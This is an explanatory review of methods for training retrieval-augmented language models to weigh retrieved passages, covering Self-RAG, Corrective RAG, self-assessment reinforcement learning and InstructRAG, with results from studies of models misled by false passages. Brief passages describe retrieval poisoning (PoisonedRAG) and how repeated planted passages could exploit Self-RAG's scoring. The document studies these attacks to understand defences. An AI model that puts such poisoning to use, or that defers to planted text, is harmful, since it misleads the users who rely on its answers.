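# Training language models to assess retrieved evidence before answering: reflection tokens, written rationales and reinforcement-learning rewards

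## What a model must judge before it relies on a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component uses a question to find pieces of text, called passages, on the web or in a private collection, and adds them to a language model's input alongside the question. The model then answers from the passages and from its memory, which is whatever it can state from its trained weights without a passage in view. Developers add retrieval because memory is often incomplete or out of date. The simplest systems search once, before the model writes anything. A search agent is a model that decides for itself what to search for, when to search again and when to answer.

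The method assumes that retrieved text is the better source. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, a feature that puts a written answer above the search results, responded to a question about how to stop cheese from sliding off a pizza with the advice to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" (Fortune, 2024). According to Digital Trends, the advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit comment that was clearly a joke. At the end of that month, Google conceded in a statement, *AI Overviews*, that some answers had been odd and erroneous, and added that many of the screenshots in circulation were fakes. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, observe that the glue answer was faithful to the page behind it. They also cite a finding that 57% of web queries bring back paragraphs that contradict one another.

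### Relevance, support and credibility

The Reddit comment was about the right subject and backed the system's answer, but nobody should have believed it. Relevance is whether a passage is about the question, support is whether it backs the answer, and credibility is whether its content deserves belief. A checker can determine relevance by comparing the passage with the question, and support by comparing it with the answer. Credibility depends on facts outside these texts, so neither comparison can determine it.

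A false passage is harder for a human reader to spot when it sounds authoritative than when it is an obvious joke. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) asked a model how many neurons the human brain contains. From memory, it gave the correct figure of about 86 billion. She then supplied passages that a language model had written to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopedia-like tone, and the model changed its answer to 97 billion. A passage containing that figure is fully relevant to the question and fully supports the answer "97 billion", so a system that graded passages only on relevance and support would accept it.

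For most search-engine test collections, human assessors recorded only whether a document was on topic. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) therefore used the Health Misinformation Track of TREC, a series of public retrieval evaluations. In that track, assessors had graded each document for usefulness, correctness and credibility.

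### Four cases

How much harm a false passage can do depends on what the model would have answered without it. The model's own answer and the passage can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases, each with its own best response. Either one counts as wrong in this table if it gives no answer.

| | Passage right | Passage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory right** | Both right: give the answer | Only memory right: keep the answer from memory |
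| **Memory wrong** | Only the passage right: take the passage's answer | Both wrong: abstain, or search again |

The glue comment belongs in the top right cell if the model could have given sensible advice unaided, and in the bottom right if it could not. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) uses a similar grid to prepare training data. It samples several answers from the model without passages to check whether the model can answer from memory, then uses GPT-4o to judge whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the correct answer. That second test does not distinguish a passage with no answer from one with a false answer. Pham Van and Tran's GRACE benchmark separates these cases by pairing a question with four versions of the same background facts: intact, with the crucial fact missing, with a wrong fact in its place, and with the right and wrong facts side by side.

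A model in use can't see which cell it is in, so it has to estimate. Pham Van and Tran give one point for a right answer, take one away for a wrong answer and give nothing for an abstention. An answer with probability *q* of being right then scores 2*q* − 1 on average, so the model should answer when *q* is above one half and abstain otherwise. A larger penalty for wrong answers raises that threshold. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should answer only when *q* is above three quarters.

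By Bayes' rule, the probability that the passage is right depends on how often each source is right in the setting at hand and on any evidence in the particular case that favours one of them. Suppose that a passage and the model's memory disagree, that exactly one is right, and that in such disputes the passage has been right three times as often as memory. Suppose also that this passage reads like a joke, and that such a tone is ten times as likely when the passage is wrong. The odds that the passage is right are then 3 to 10, so memory's answer has about a 77% chance of being right. The same tone would count for less in a setting where passages were almost always right.

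A rule such as "follow the passage" leaves out both ingredients. Pham Van and Tran tested methods on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and scored each by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. No method did well both when the supplied facts were right and when the crucial fact was wrong. Methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored between 64 and 72 with right facts and between −57 and −74 when the crucial fact was wrong. Methods that started from the model's memory avoided most of that loss, but two of them scored only 40 and 1 with right facts.

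### The clues in the text, and how each can mislead

Retrieved passages usually come without a score for truthfulness, so the first check available to a model is whether a passage agrees with what it remembers from training. A passage that recommends glue in the sauce contradicts almost everything in the training text about cooking, which is a reason to doubt it. But memory is also unreliable, especially on obscure subjects. On a set of yes/no questions about housing statutes, Qwen's unaided answers were wrong 60% of the time. Pham Van and Tran's system, which weighs memory against the supplied text, scored 2.0 points on that set, compared with 11.4 for a plain reader.

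A model also cannot tell from a conflict between sources alone which one is wrong. AdaCAD, a decoding method, gives the supplied text more weight the more that text shifts the model's next-word prediction. When the text contained wrong facts, the average weight on Llama-3.1-8B was nearly the same whether the model's unaided answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On questions Llama could answer alone, AdaCAD gave wrong answers 69.7% of the time when supplied with wrong facts, compared with 19.9% for the plain reader.

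Models also struggle to use what they remember once they are given a passage. On questions they had answered correctly unaided, Qwen and Llama, used as plain readers, were right with only 8.2% and 12.0% of the wrong contexts, respectively. Llama's failures were mostly abstentions. When the models first wrote down what they could recall and a second component weighed those notes, the figures rose to 67.0% and 32.2%. The contexts were lists of facts from a database rather than prose, so the exact rates may not hold for web pages.

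Agreement among passages seems more reliable, provided that they didn't copy one another. If five cooking sites independently recommend less sauce and one comment recommends glue, a model should trust the five. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models distinguish independent agreement from repetition. It gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that differed in one detail, each with an invented source. The tables described fictional people, buildings and events, so the models could not rely on memory. They normally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice, under two user names, every model switched to it, and preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points. Repeating it under the same user name shifted preference by 30.0 points, while naming both users above a single copy shifted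 it by only 6.2. The models responded far more to repeated text, which an attacker can easily produce, than to the number of users cited as sources.

The pages also include details and signs of origin, such as a publisher's name, a date or a precise figure. Schuster and colleagues found that models consistently favoured government sources, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking would have helped against the Reddit comment, but it would hurt wherever an institution is wrong and an individual is right. Source labels are also only text, so a forger can add them. Precise figures, such as "about 1/8 cup" and "97 billion", are no safer as a guide.

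When neither table had a source, there was no basis for choosing between them, so the sensible response was to abstain by selecting "Can't be answered", which the researchers included as an option. Only one of the 13 models gave this option an average probability above 50%, and seven gave it less than 3%.

Style is the last clue and probably the weakest. People tend to read scientific references and a neutral tone as signs of care. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) examined how models respond to such features, using 238 contested questions and 2,208 paragraphs from the web. According to *SealQA* (2025), a benchmark paper on models that search, the earlier study found that models put surface relevance ahead of these signs. A page that echoes the question's wording has an advantage whatever its quality. Training a model to favor a scholarly tone would probably not solve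 this, because, as Wei, Hu and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), language models have made it easy to produce fluent, authoritative-looking falsehoods.

### How often models fail without special training

Yigit-Sert first asked models 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, without giving them any passages. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. She then asked the questions again with three passages each time and counted how often a model dropped a correct answer. She instructed the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

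| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One false, two from Wikipedia | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two false, one from Wikipedia | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

When all the passages were false, GPT-4o and Llama both lost a correct answer in about 56% of cases. But more than a third of the correct answers also disappeared with Wikipedia text (first row), which Yigit-Sert had retrieved automatically and which may often have lacked the needed fact. The falsehood itself added about 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. The 56% therefore overestimates deference, the switch from a correct answer to a false one because the passages state the false one, since some of the losses came from distraction. Wrong answers were also more assertive with false passages than with Wikipedia text, averaging 1.6 points higher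 on a scale from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). The sample is small, the false passages are synthetic, and one researcher judged the answers by hand.

Amirshahi and colleagues used real web pages as well as machine-written ones. Their general-health set has 27 questions with known answers, on matters such as duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples. They showed each model one document at a time and measured how often its answer matched the medical consensus. A "Liar" document is one that a language model wrote from scratch to argue for the wrong answer. These are the results for neutrally worded questions:

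| Model | No document | Helpful page | Harmful page | Liar document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

These losses are much larger than Yigit-Sert's. GPT-5, newly released at the time, did not do meaningfully better than the small Llama model when shown the Liar document. With 27 questions, the first column is uncertain by about 15 points either way, which is too little to explain a fall from 81.6% to 2.6%. GPT-5 did better on a second set of questions, about COVID-19 treatments, at 80.2% with harmful pages and 31.1% with Liar documents. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained their models harder against pandemic falsehoods. If so, the resistance comes from knowledge of one topic and would help little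 with a question about warts or pizza.

GPT-4.1 matched the consensus in only 1.7% of cases when given a Liar document alone and a question that leaned toward the truth. Adding a helpful document raised that to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the two, which is still far below the 92.5% it reached with no document. In pools of ten passages, accuracy was at or near 100% with eight helpful passages and about 4% with eight Liar passages and two helpful ones. The answers followed the majority of the passages, which is reasonable unless someone has filled the pool with misleading ones.

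### Two ways to train a better reader

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples that pair an input with the output the trainers want. For the pizza question, an example might contain the question, several passages including the glue comment, and a written answer that sets the comment aside and explains why. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the next word in the example more likely. After many examples the model imitates the answers, but it may learn the judgement behind them or only their phrasing. Schuster and colleagues used fine-tuning to make Gemma-3-4B less sensitive to repetition. They trained it to give the same answer probabilities when a table was repeated as the original model gave without the repetition. The training did not indicate which table was true. Together with a prompt about credibility, it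 cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, even for types of source left out of the training.

Reinforcement learning doesn't give the model an answer to copy. The model makes a complete attempt at a question, called a rollout, which may include searches and written reasoning. A scoring program gives the attempt a reward, and the update makes the choices in well-rewarded attempts more likely and those in poorly rewarded ones less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method, compares several rollouts of the same question. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward also scores intermediate steps, such as citing a passage that supports a claim. Trainers don't have to write example assessments of evidence, which saves a lot of work, but they also don't choose how the model earns its reward. If nine in ten training questions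 come with right passages, a model that copies whatever it retrieves is rewarded nine times in ten, and copying the glue comment barely lowers its total reward. The same model will be wrong on three questions in four if it is moved to a collection where one passage in four is right.

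## Self-reflection tokens that grade retrieved passages

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, used supervised fine-tuning to make a model grade the passages it retrieves and the answers it writes. Their method, Self-RAG, adds special symbols called reflection tokens to the model's vocabulary. A language model writes by predicting one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. A Self-RAG model predicts its grades in the same way, in the middle of its answer. There are four types:

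| Token type | What it records | Values | Labels from GPT-4 | Critic's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs a passage | Yes, no, continue with the current passage | 12,594 | 93.8% |
| Relevance | Whether the passage has useful information for the question | Relevant, irrelevant | 19,317 | 80.2% |
| Support | Whether the passage backs the sentence | Fully, partially, no support | 11,181 | 93.5% |
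| Usefulness | Whether the response is a helpful answer | 1 to 5 | 3,831 | 73.5% |

### From GPT-4's ratings to a trained model

Hiring people to label this much data would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 an instruction and a few worked examples for each token type and collected its ratings. They checked 20 ratings of each type by hand and agreed with 19 each for retrieval and relevance, 18 for support and 16 for usefulness.

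They then fine-tuned a critic to predict GPT-4's ratings, starting from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights. The last column of the table gives the critic's accuracy on examples held out from its training. The critic's relevance grades differed from GPT-4's about one time in five.

The critic annotated the training text for a second model, the generator. Asai and colleagues started with 145,619 existing pairs of instructions and answers. For each pair, the critic predicted whether retrieval would help. If so, a search component fetched passages, and the critic graded each one for relevance and for its support of the next sentence in the answer. A program inserted one passage and its grades into the text, and the critic added a usefulness rating at the end. The researchers finished this annotation before training the generator. The generator learned to predict both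 the answers and the grades, so it no longer needs the critic once trained. The researchers excluded the words of the passages from the training objective, so the generator didn't learn to write passages itself.

The rule for choosing the inserted passage limits what the generator can learn about false passages. The program looked for a relevant passage that at least partly supported the existing answer, and chose at random only if it found none. Most of the existing answers were presumably right, and the program left out passages that contradicted a right answer whenever a supporting one was available. Supporting passages in the training text were therefore nearly always accurate, so training did little to teach the generator to distinguish support from accuracy.

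The instructions for grading support told GPT-4 to "not use any external information/knowledge to judge whether the output is true". The instructions for usefulness asked whether a response was helpful and informative, regardless of whether it was factual. In one worked example, the question was who was prime minister of the UK in 2023, and the response said that Boris Johnson had held the office from 2019 to 2022. This is true but doesn't answer the question, so it received a 2. For relevance, an example marked a passage about the minimum age for US senators as irrelevant to a question about the House of Representatives. These labels are sensible for relevance and support, but none of them concerns credibility.

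The prompts also asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings. The reflection tokens record only the rating, whereas other methods fine-tune a model to write out its reasons.

### How the grades choose an answer

When a Self-RAG model starts a sentence, it compares the probabilities of the "yes" and "no" retrieval tokens. It searches if "yes" has more than a set share of the two, which was 20% for most of the original tests. It then reads each passage separately and writes one candidate sentence for each. Every candidate gets a score:

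score = *p* + 1.0 × *R* + 1.0 × *S* + 0.5 × *U*

- *p* is the probability of the sentence, given the question, the passage and the text so far.
- *R* is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant".
- *S* is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported", after scaling the three support probabilities to add up to one.
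- *U* is an average over the five usefulness ratings, which count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, weighted by their probabilities.

The model keeps the two best partial answers at each step and returns the best complete one. The default weights are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and a developer can change them without retraining. In the original tests, a higher weight on support made citations more accurate but the text less fluent. A developer can also discard every candidate that receives an unwanted token, such as "no support".

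Suppose that a search on the earlier question about neurons in the human brain returns one passage with the correct 86 billion and one with the false 97 billion. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula:

| | Passage with 86 billion | Passage with 97 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability, *p* | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Relevance, *R* | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Support, *S* | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Usefulness, *U* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
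| **Score** | **2.85** | **2.85** |

Both candidates match their own passages, so both get high grades. The model's memory of the correct figure can lower *p* for the false answer, as it does here, but none of the grades is meant to measure that memory. A false passage that states its claim a little more directly offsets this reduction. Doubling the weight on support would put the false answer ahead, 3.83 to 3.79, and discarding unsupported candidates would remove neither answer.

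Reading the passages separately adds to the problem, because the model never processes the two figures together and so can't detect that they conflict. For true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, Self-RAG combines the scores for each option across passages, which an attacker could exploit by planting several copies of the same false passage.

The support token catches a different kind of error. In one of Asai and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he had stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its own sentence as contradictory. But the model would also mark a true sentence as contradictory if it conflicted with a false passage.

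Even the relevance grade can be wrong when a passage is about something with a similar name. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, the model retrieved a passage about *Lying*, a book by Sam Harris, and named Harris as the author. It graded the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported, and gave the response a 5. The human annotators rejected the first two grades because the passage was about another book.

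### The original results and later comparisons

In 2023, Self-RAG did better than most systems of its size. The table shows results from four of the original tests. PopQA contains questions about obscure people, works and places, PubHealth contains health claims to be judged true or false, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. The last column measures whether the passages cited in long answers fully support the claims attached to them. All the models in the table had access to retrieved passages during testing.

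| Model | PopQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training pairs without passages or tokens | 48.7 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 46.7 | 40.2 | 48.0 | 5.5 |
| ChatGPT | 50.8 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |

The second row shows how much of the gain came from the training pairs alone. On PubHealth, the test closest to judging truth, they account for most of Self-RAG's lead over Alpaca, an earlier instruction-tuned model. The pairs included almost 10,000 fact-checking examples from the FEVER dataset, which may have helped. The passages and tokens had by far their largest effect on citation precision, which measures nearly the same thing as the support token.

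Self-RAG also answered almost entirely from its passages. On PopQA and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved text, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models. This is mostly a strength when the passages come from Wikipedia, as they did in these tests, but it would be a weakness when the passages lack the correct answer and the model has to rely on its memory.

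Researchers still use Self-RAG as a baseline. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026) tested it on completing facts that seldom appear in text, such as where a little-known person studied. Self-RAG 7B gave an exact match 54.2% of the time. RECOMP, which summarises passages before the model reads them, reached 37.1% with Llama 2 7B. The paper's own method reached 58.6% with the same Llama model and no fine-tuning, by searching for several wordings of each relation. It also used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, to summarise the passages, so its 4.4-point lead over Self-RAG doesn't come from better retrieval alone. Self-RAG still does fairly well on this task, but the task only measures how well a system finds rare facts in Wikipedia, not whether it resists false ones.

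Tests with false passages raise doubts about retrieval systems in general. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack that adds five malicious texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million clean ones. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. According to *Architecture Matters* (2026), a later benchmark with 13 attacks and seven defences found that poisoned texts also work against more advanced retrieval systems, although systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted them markedly better. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduced a fact-checking dataset with supporting, misleading and unrelated evidence. Every retrieval system tested did worse with potentially misleading evidence than with no retrieval at all, and human annotators did better than the systems.

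None of these figures isolates the effect of reflection tokens, which would require testing a Self-RAG model on the same false passages with and without the token scores. The instructions GPT-4 followed when labelling the examples remain the stronger reason to expect the tokens to fail.

### Corrective RAG: a separate grader

A model has to learn Self-RAG's tokens before it can use them. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) moved the grading into a separate, much smaller model so that any generator could benefit. This evaluator, a version of T5-large with 0.77 billion weights, reads the question with one passage at a time and gives a score between −1 and 1.

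Its labels came from an existing dataset, PopQA, which records the title of the Wikipedia article about each question's subject. Yan and colleagues used that title to find good examples and randomly sampled other passages from the search results as bad ones. They acknowledge that a passage found through the title may not be fully relevant, and nobody checked whether any of the passages were true.

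The scores lead to one of three actions, with thresholds of 0.59 and −0.99 on PopQA:

- **Correct:** At least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, drops the irrelevant strips and gives the rest to the generator.
- **Incorrect:** Every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** In all other cases, the system uses both the filtered passages and the web.

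The score measures a passage's relevance, not its truth, although names such as "Correct" suggest otherwise. A passage with the false figure of 97 billion neurons would probably score well above 0.59. The filter would then keep the sentence with that figure, which is the most relevant one in the passage. Because one high score is enough for "Correct", the passage would also stop the system from searching the web, even if everything else it had retrieved was useless. The system considers credibility only in the web search, where its designers built in a preference for pages such as Wikipedia.

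The evaluator also seems to judge relevance superficially. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) rebuilt the system with the original evaluator and a different generator, and examined nine of the evaluator's decisions with SHAP, which estimates how much each word raised or lowered a score. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" and Feilden's Wikipedia article, "Henry" and "occupation" raised the score. With a passage about mitochondria, "Henry" lowered it. A correct passage about who directed *Titanic* received a low score, apparently because film titles were rare in the training data. Nine cases are too few to settle how the evaluator works, but they suggest that it mostly matches names. It might therefore give a high score to a forged biography of Feilden, which would also contain his name and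 an occupation.

A high score did not guarantee a right answer even with ordinary passages. For 40 questions about people's religion, the most common grade was "Correct", yet the system answered 5.0% of them correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on the right subject but lacked the answer. In a single run over all 1,385 PopQA questions, the rebuilt system scored 54.4%, and a plain system that used the top passage scored 51.4%.

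Yan and colleagues reported larger gains. They ran several methods on PopQA with two versions of Llama 2 7B, one with Self-RAG's training and one without:

| Method | With Self-RAG's training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 29.0 |
| Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 54.9 |
| Both combined | 61.8 | 49.0 |

Some of the gain over Self-RAG comes from the web results rather than better grading, since giving them to Self-RAG as well raised its score from 54.9 to 57.9. With the Self-RAG-trained model, removing any one of the three actions lowered corrective RAG's score by at most 1.5 points, while removing the filter on strips lowered it by 5.6. Cutting irrelevant text from the passages therefore contributed more than the choice among the three actions. The evaluator identified good retrieval results 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT with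 different prompts, but this test also used PopQA, where the evaluator's labels came from.

Yan and colleagues also removed some of the accurate passages at random. As they removed more, Self-RAG's accuracy fell faster than the combined system's. This tests how the systems handle missing evidence, which is the problem corrective RAG was built for. A system that detects missing evidence can search again, but a false passage hides the fact that evidence is missing.

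The right-hand column shows that Self-RAG did far worse than plain retrieval when Llama 2 had not been trained to use the tokens. Later comparisons may have the same problem. *EvidentialRAG* (2026), which proposes a way to handle conflicting sources, runs Self-RAG and corrective RAG as baselines with the same generator and search collection. It describes the results as comparisons of matched systems, whose settings may differ from the originals. Sharing a generator is fair to methods that work with any generator, but it can put Self-RAG at a disadvantage if that generator has not been trained to use the tokens.

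### Self-assessment: grading the search

A search agent must also judge when it has found enough. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make that judgment in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. In one example, the agent had to identify the oldest Catholic university that fits the question. An agent trained with an earlier method assumed that the University of Pennsylvania was Catholic and stopped searching. The new agent identified the conditions it had not yet confirmed, searched for them and arrived at Villanova University.

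During training, the agent searches and answers as usual. The same model then reads a record of the attempt in a fresh context and is instructed to evaluate it. It lists what the question requires, checks which requirements the retrieved evidence has settled, and ends with COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE. If the verdict is INCOMPLETE, the agent receives the assessment as a user message, searches further, and revises its answer.

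Nobody labels the verdicts. The only outside labels are the reference answers to the training questions, and the reward depends on how the agent's answer compares with them before and after an assessment:

total reward = final reward × 0.8^(*n* − 1) + 0.5 × assessment reward

Here *n* is the number of assessments. Each extra one shrinks the reward for the final answer, so the agent has a reason to search thoroughly the first time. After training, it works without the assessment step. The last column below assumes two assessments and a final reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

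| Answer before and after | Assessment reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Right, then right | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, then wrong | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Right, then wrong | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The first two rows have the same reward so that the agent can't gain by starting with a wrong answer and then fixing it, as it could if a correction were rewarded more than a correct answer that stayed correct. The reward still depends only on whether the answer was correct before and after the assessment, not on whether the assessment was accurate.

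Lee and colleagues compared the method with four other ways of training search agents, using the same small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same 45,000 training questions for each. Across ten benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers, their agent averaged 42.9%, compared with 34.5% for the best alternative. The advantage was largest on questions that require several linked facts, such as those in 2WikiMultihopQA, where their agent scored 64.5% and the next best agent scored 44.0%. On Natural Questions, where a single search is often enough, their agent scored 50.8%, slightly below the best alternative's 51.5%.

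Training changed the agent's behaviour as the method intends. By the end, it issued more than six different queries per question on average, and its searches found more of the documents containing the needed evidence. The assessment step needed its two reward terms to work well, because without them performance peaked midway through training and then fell sharply.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to notice missing information. A false passage is a different problem, because the information appears to be there. If a page wrongly described some other university as the oldest Catholic one, the requirement would look settled and the verdict could be COMPLETE. In principle, the penalty for replacing a right answer with a wrong one during revision could teach an agent to distrust false pages that lead it to do so. But Lee and colleagues retrieved their passages from a copy of Wikipedia,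 where the agent would seldom have encountered false pages.

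## Fine-tuning on written explanations of which passages to trust

A reflection token records a grade but not the reason for it. In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) trained models to write out their reasons in a text called a rationale. The model goes through the retrieved passages, names the useful ones, explains how they lead to an answer and then states the answer.

### Where the rationales come from

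The method starts with ordinary pairs of questions and correct answers. For each pair, a search component fetches five or ten passages from Wikipedia. A model, by default Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then receives the question, the passages and the correct answer, with instructions to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to that answer. If no passage agrees with the answer, the model has to explain the answer from its own knowledge. The method needs no human annotators and no stronger model, whereas Self-RAG relied on GPT-4 for its labels.

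The model that learns from the rationales is, by default, the same Llama model that wrote them. In the version that needs less compute, its weights stay fixed and the prompt contains two example questions with their rationales. In the other version, fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce each rationale from the question and passages, this time without being given the correct answer.

Wei and colleagues checked whether each rationale contained the text of the correct answer. When at least one passage contained it, 98% of the rationales did too. Over all the training questions the figure was 89%, because some searches had found nothing useful. They left it to future work to filter out the rationales that failed this check.

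### Gains on five sets of questions

The table compares methods that all use Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need long answers.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | ASQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages in the prompt, no training | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 40.0 | 43.4 |
| InstructRAG, examples in the prompt | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 44.7 | 50.4 |
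| Self-RAG | 55.8 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.9 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
| InstructRAG, fine-tuned | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 47.6 | 57.2 |

The most informative comparison is with fine-tuning on answers alone, which used the same questions and passages. InstructRAG's lead over it ranges from 1.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 9.1 on Natural Questions. The comparison with Self-RAG is less fair because that model learned from Self-RAG's own general training data rather than each test's training questions.

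The scoring also favours rationales. On four of the five sets, an output counts as right if the correct answer appears anywhere in it, and a rationale may mention several candidates before giving a final answer. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs tend to score higher. When they had GPT-4o judge the Natural Questions outputs instead, the rationales' lead over fine-tuning on answers fell from 9.1 points to 4.6.

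The InstructRAG paper tested resistance to noise by retrieving increasing numbers of passages per question, which reduced the share that was useful. The ordinary methods levelled off or got worse, while InstructRAG kept improving. The added passages were lower-ranked Wikipedia text, so most were probably irrelevant rather than false. Like the tests of Self-RAG, this one measured whether a model can find the relevant passage.

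### A writer who already knows the answer

The model that writes the rationales has an easier task than the model that learns from them. Suppose it receives the question about neurons in the human brain, one passage that gives 86 billion and another that gives 97 billion, and is told that 86 billion is correct. It can reject the second passage because the figure doesn't match, then write a fluent paragraph about how much more precise the first one is. The learner later sees two such passages without the answer. If the paragraph had identified a real clue, such as an old date or a joking tone, the learner could look for similar clues elsewhere. But if the passages are equally well written, the stated reason played no part in the choice, and the learner learns only to write such a paragraph about whichever figure it selects.

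The instruction to fall back on memory creates another problem. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the retrieved passages contained the correct answer for only 40.7% of the questions. For many of the rest, the model writing the rationales had to explain an answer from memory, whether or not its memory contained the facts. These examples show the learner how to set passages aside and answer from memory, which works only when its memory is correct. The instructions for writing rationales include no option to abstain or search again.

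The model's answer can contradict its own reasoning. Asked where Catherine Tishem was born, the model cited a passage according to which she came from Breda and moved to Norwich in exile, and inferred that she was not born in Norwich. From another passage it concluded that she was born in Antwerp. It then answered "Norwich", which was the reference answer. A program that looks for the word "Norwich" accepts this output, while a language model acting as judge detected the contradiction. Wei and colleagues suggest that in such cases the answer comes from memory, but they don't report how often this happens.

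Researchers still use language models to write training explanations from known correct answers. For *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini received each question with its correct answer and supporting documents, and wrote the reasoning that connects them. During training, the diffusion model received only the supporting documents, so it had no practice in rejecting passages.

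### Whether models learn the reasons or the form

If the reasons matter, rationales written without access to the evidence should be much less useful for training. Wei and colleagues tested several ways of producing them, with these results after fine-tuning:

| How the training text was produced | PopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| With the passages and the correct answer | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Without the correct answer | 65.2 | 46.4 |
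| Without the passages | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| Fixed sentence naming the passages that contain the answer | 59.6 | 46.3 |
| Answers alone, no rationale | 61.0 | 43.8 |

Hiding the correct answer from the writer lowered the score by only about one point, so knowledge of the answer was not the main source of the gain. Developers could avoid the problem by hiding the answer, with little loss in performance.

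The third row is harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn to judge passages. Its rationales came from a writer who couldn't see the passages and so couldn't give a reason for preferring one, but they still preserved 3.5 points of the 5.2-point gain on PopQA and 1.4 of the 3.8 points on ASQA. Much of the benefit seems to come from writing out relevant knowledge before answering, helped by a scoring rule that favours long outputs. Showing the writer the passages added another 1.7 points on PopQA and 2.4 on ASQA. The fixed sentence did surprisingly well on ASQA, but on PopQA it was worse than no rationale.

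A test on programming problems also suggests that models partly learn the form of the explanations. After fine-tuning on PopQA rationales, the model solved 60.4% of the problems at the first attempt with no retrieved text to judge, up from 58.5%. Wei and colleagues observed that it wrote more comments explaining its code. With retrieved text, the score rose from 59.8% to 64.6%.

Another way to avoid explanations based on hindsight is to give the model that writes them the same information as the model that learns from them. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote its reasoning from only a question and retrieved documents, and smaller Qwen models learned to imitate it. The smaller models could in principle reach the same conclusions from the same text. But if the larger model relies on a false passage, it will pass the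 mistake on unless someone checks its answers. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) instead gave the writing model a hint about where the evidence was and discarded demonstrations that mentioned the hint or used it to skip a search step.

### Training on a verdict for each document

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, tested more directly whether models learn more from explanations than from answers. Their models first write a structured trace containing a verdict on each document (supports, partially supports or irrelevant), a key fact from each relevant document, and a rough label for source quality based on the web address. The model then assigns the whole set to one of five patterns: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation. Finally, it answers with citations or refuses in a fixed phrase.

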